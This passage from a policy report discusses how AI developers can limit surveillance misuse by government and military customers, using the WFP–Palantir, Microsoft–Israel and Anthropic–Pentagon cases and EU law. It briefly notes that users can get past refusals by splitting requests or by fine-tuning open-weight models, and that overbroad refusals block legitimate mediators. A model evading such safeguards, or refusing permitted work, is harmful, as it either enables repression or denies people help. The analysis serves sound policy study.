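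Resellers create another gap. OpenAI once barred military use of its models, but the Pentagon had access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was not subject to the same policies, according to employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models.

Strict checks can also exclude the wrong people. A ministry can easily produce official papers and a government address, while a peace group in the same country may be unregistered because the ministry refused to register it. The developer could accept a reference from a foreign partner or donor instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains in *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) that companies often assess customers and contracts but impose no real consequence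 when a customer falls short.

A contract can forbid the customer from using the product for repression and the developer from reusing the customer's data. If either side breaks these terms, the other has grounds to end the relationship, but the terms are of little use if nobody can detect a violation.

### The World Food Programme and Palantir

In February 2019 WFP announced a five-year partnership worth $45 million with Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining and analysing data. Palantir's early investors included the CIA's venture fund, and its customers include armies, intelligence agencies and the US immigration enforcement service.

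WFP wanted to combine its data on food supplies and deliveries so that it could buy and transport food more cheaply. It said that an earlier tool built with Palantir had saved more than $30 million. It also said that Palantir would not receive data identifying the people WFP fed, and could not use WFP's data for its own commercial purposes. Palantir generally answers such criticism by saying that its customers control their data and that it does not sell that data.

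More than 60 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter, asking WFP to reconsider the agreement, publish its terms and submit it to independent review. They feared that Palantir's software could reveal sensitive patterns even in data without names, and that WFP would find it hard to stop using the company's software later.

WFP's assurance addresses the risk of a leaked list of names but not the risk of harm to groups, because records of how much food goes to each village can show where a displaced minority has settled. However, a contract that keeps the data under WFP's control would prevent Palantir from showing them to another client, and there is no public evidence that Palantir did so. The critics' request to see the terms was reasonable, since outsiders could not otherwise tell how strong the limits were.

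The choice of supplier can be dangerous however the data is handled. The Houthis have detained UN staff on accusations of spying, and an authority like that could easily treat a contract with an intelligence contractor as proof of spying.

### Safeguards inside the product

A developer can train a model to refuse requests to choose or locate named people for arrest or attack. This stops careless users and slows large-scale misuse. It does much less to stop a patient user who splits the request into questions that each look harmless. If the refusals are too broad, the model will also refuse to help a mediator with a legitimate map.

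Monitoring can detect some misuse that refusals miss, because it can cover weeks of a customer's activity. But as with conflict forecasts, most alarms are false when what they are meant to detect is rare. If 100 of a model's 100,000 customers were security services hunting critics, and software flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

If a developer's staff read flagged material, they will mostly be reading innocent customers' files. Aid agencies and mediators would probably be flagged more often than other customers, because their files contain many references to named people, ethnic groups and armed men. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Human review could let a stranger read what a militia deputy told a mediator in confidence.

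An agency can reduce that exposure by choosing a service that keeps no copy of its material and doesn't train models on it. A hacker can't steal a deleted prompt from the developer, and a court can't order the developer to produce it. But if journalists later report that a customer was tracking dissidents, the developer can't check what that customer did.

Customer-held keys work in a similar way. The customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, so the developer can't read the files or give a government a readable copy. An ordinary model still has to work on the unencrypted text, so the keys protect files in storage much better than files in use.

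These privacy safeguards are also dual-use, because a key that protects an aid agency from its supplier also protects a security service from its supplier. A developer could give the most privacy to customers that it has checked and that have no power to detain anyone, and require outside oversight of those that do. Under OpenAI's principles, which go some way towards this, suitable government oversight officials should be able to see how an agency uses a high-risk system, with audit logs where needed. This helps only if the officials are independent of the people doing the spying.

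### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper said the system had been running since 2022. In May 2025, Microsoft had announced that a first review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza.

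Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 August by hiring the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and said its standard terms prohibited such use. Investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and emails, without opening the military's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled the services concerned, 50 days after the article appeared.

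The Israeli military had said that its work with companies was based on legally supervised agreements, and denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft gave defence ministry representatives a chance to show that their use complied with its terms. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) records that six rights groups called the decision a positive step but wanted Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israeli authorities. Microsoft kept other business with the ministry and continued to help protect Israel's computer networks.

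Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments worked as intended, but they also meant that Microsoft learned of the alleged surveillance from the newspaper. Business records can provide some of the missing information. A sudden rise in a customer's use of storage or translation doesn't show what the customer is storing or translating, but it can give a developer reason to ask.

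Microsoft's decision to stop supplying the services may also have done little for the people in the recordings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites public reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, by Davies and Abraham (2026), reported the end of the inquiry in June 2026. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews as circumstances change, and better guidance for staff. Employees can report concerns anonymously through a new channel, which could be valuable because an engineer may notice something that an auditor reading invoices would miss. The published summary leaves out how the unit had used the AI services, so outsiders still can't judge how serious the breach was.

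### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military. When Anthropic tried to keep limits in its dealings with its own government, the government punished it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

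The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

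On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that there were two designations, made under different laws, and that it challenged them in separate courts.

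The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic in contract talks "we are very close here."

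On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk covered by the law. The majority reasoned that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

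Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, but they also differ on whether the government was punishing speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

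Even if Anthropic wins, the limits it fought for would do little for people in most conflicts. They protected Americans from mass surveillance, while the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The surveillance ban would not have protected a Yemeni family on an aid list.

The limits were also hard to enforce. The California court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. Software scored the prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Microsoft could at least switch off a service that ran on its own computers.

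OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions as red lines. It says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that American law on surveillance and autonomous weapons has wide loopholes, so a promise to follow the law adds little. The objection is even stronger in a country where police can legally arrest people for criticising the president.

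The dispute also shows the risk of depending on one supplier. Several civilian agencies lost access to Claude within days because of a quarrel about military contracts. An aid agency whose food deliveries depended on such a service would need advance notice of any cutoff and a way to move its data elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards fail once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer doesn't know who the users are, can't see what they do and can't take the model back. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can train those refusals away. A licence that forbids surveillance won't deter users who don't fear a lawsuit.

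Withdrawing such models now would deprive mediators of a private way to analyse their notes, and it would not remove the copies security services already have. A developer can still test a new model for its ability to identify and track people, and withhold the weights if the model would add much to what existing ones can do.

### What the law requires of developers

If one supplier's limits mostly lead a government to switch to another, rules that apply to all suppliers could achieve more, but the existing rules are narrow.

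The EU revised its export controls in 2021 to cover more surveillance technology. Exporters need a licence for products on a common list, which includes certain systems that tap internet traffic on large networks and map a person's or group's relations. For unlisted surveillance products, a company needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the company's own checks show that the product is intended for such use, it has to inform the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

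These rules apply to products specially designed for covert surveillance. They usually wouldn't cover a general language model or a program that draws networks from a spreadsheet, even if a ministry bought it to find dissidents. They apply only to exports from the EU, so they don't govern a sale from California.

The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as using profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. But it exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same system for police work or aid, the Act covers those uses. The Act mainly concerns AI sold or used in the EU, so it offers little protection to people elsewhere whose own governments watch them.

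The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply much more widely but are not legally binding. Under them, companies should look for harm that they cause, contribute to or are linked to through their customers. A company should use its influence to stop the harm, consider ending the relationship if it can't, and help repair damage it caused or contributed to. Microsoft says its human rights programme follows these principles. Its summary of the Israeli case describes an investigation and a cut-off, but no remedy for Palestinians whose calls the unit may have stored.

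European data protection law adds firmer duties when a charity it covers hires a developer to process personal data. The developer may use the data only on the charity's instructions. These duties protect the charity's own files but don't restrict what the developer sells to an army.

### Requirements for developers

Developers already have these legal duties where EU law applies:

- When they process personal data for a customer, follow its instructions, report breaches to it without undue delay, allow audits, and delete or return the data at the end.
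- Get a licence before exporting listed surveillance products, and tell the authorities if they know that an unlisted one is meant for repression.
- Keep prohibited AI practices off the EU market, except where the military and national security exclusion applies.
- Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office if they make the most powerful general-purpose models.

The following are proposals that go beyond those duties:

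- Check the identity, data sources and intended recipients of any customer that wants to analyse named people in a conflict. Repeat the check after a change of government, and require resellers to do the same.
- Refuse to choose or locate named people for arrest or attack, and apply this to government contracts as well. Let mediators whom the developer has checked analyse their own notes.
- Offer aid agencies and mediators a service that keeps no copies and doesn't train on their material. Send misuse alerts to an independent reviewer whom both sides accept, so that the developer's staff don't read the files.
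- Require customers with police or military powers to keep usage logs that an independent auditor can inspect, and publish how many of them have exceptions from the standard policy.
- Tell a customer when a government demands its data, unless the law forbids it.
- Keep the technical power to cut off a customer that uses the product for repression. Give aid agencies notice and time to move their data before ending service for any other reason.
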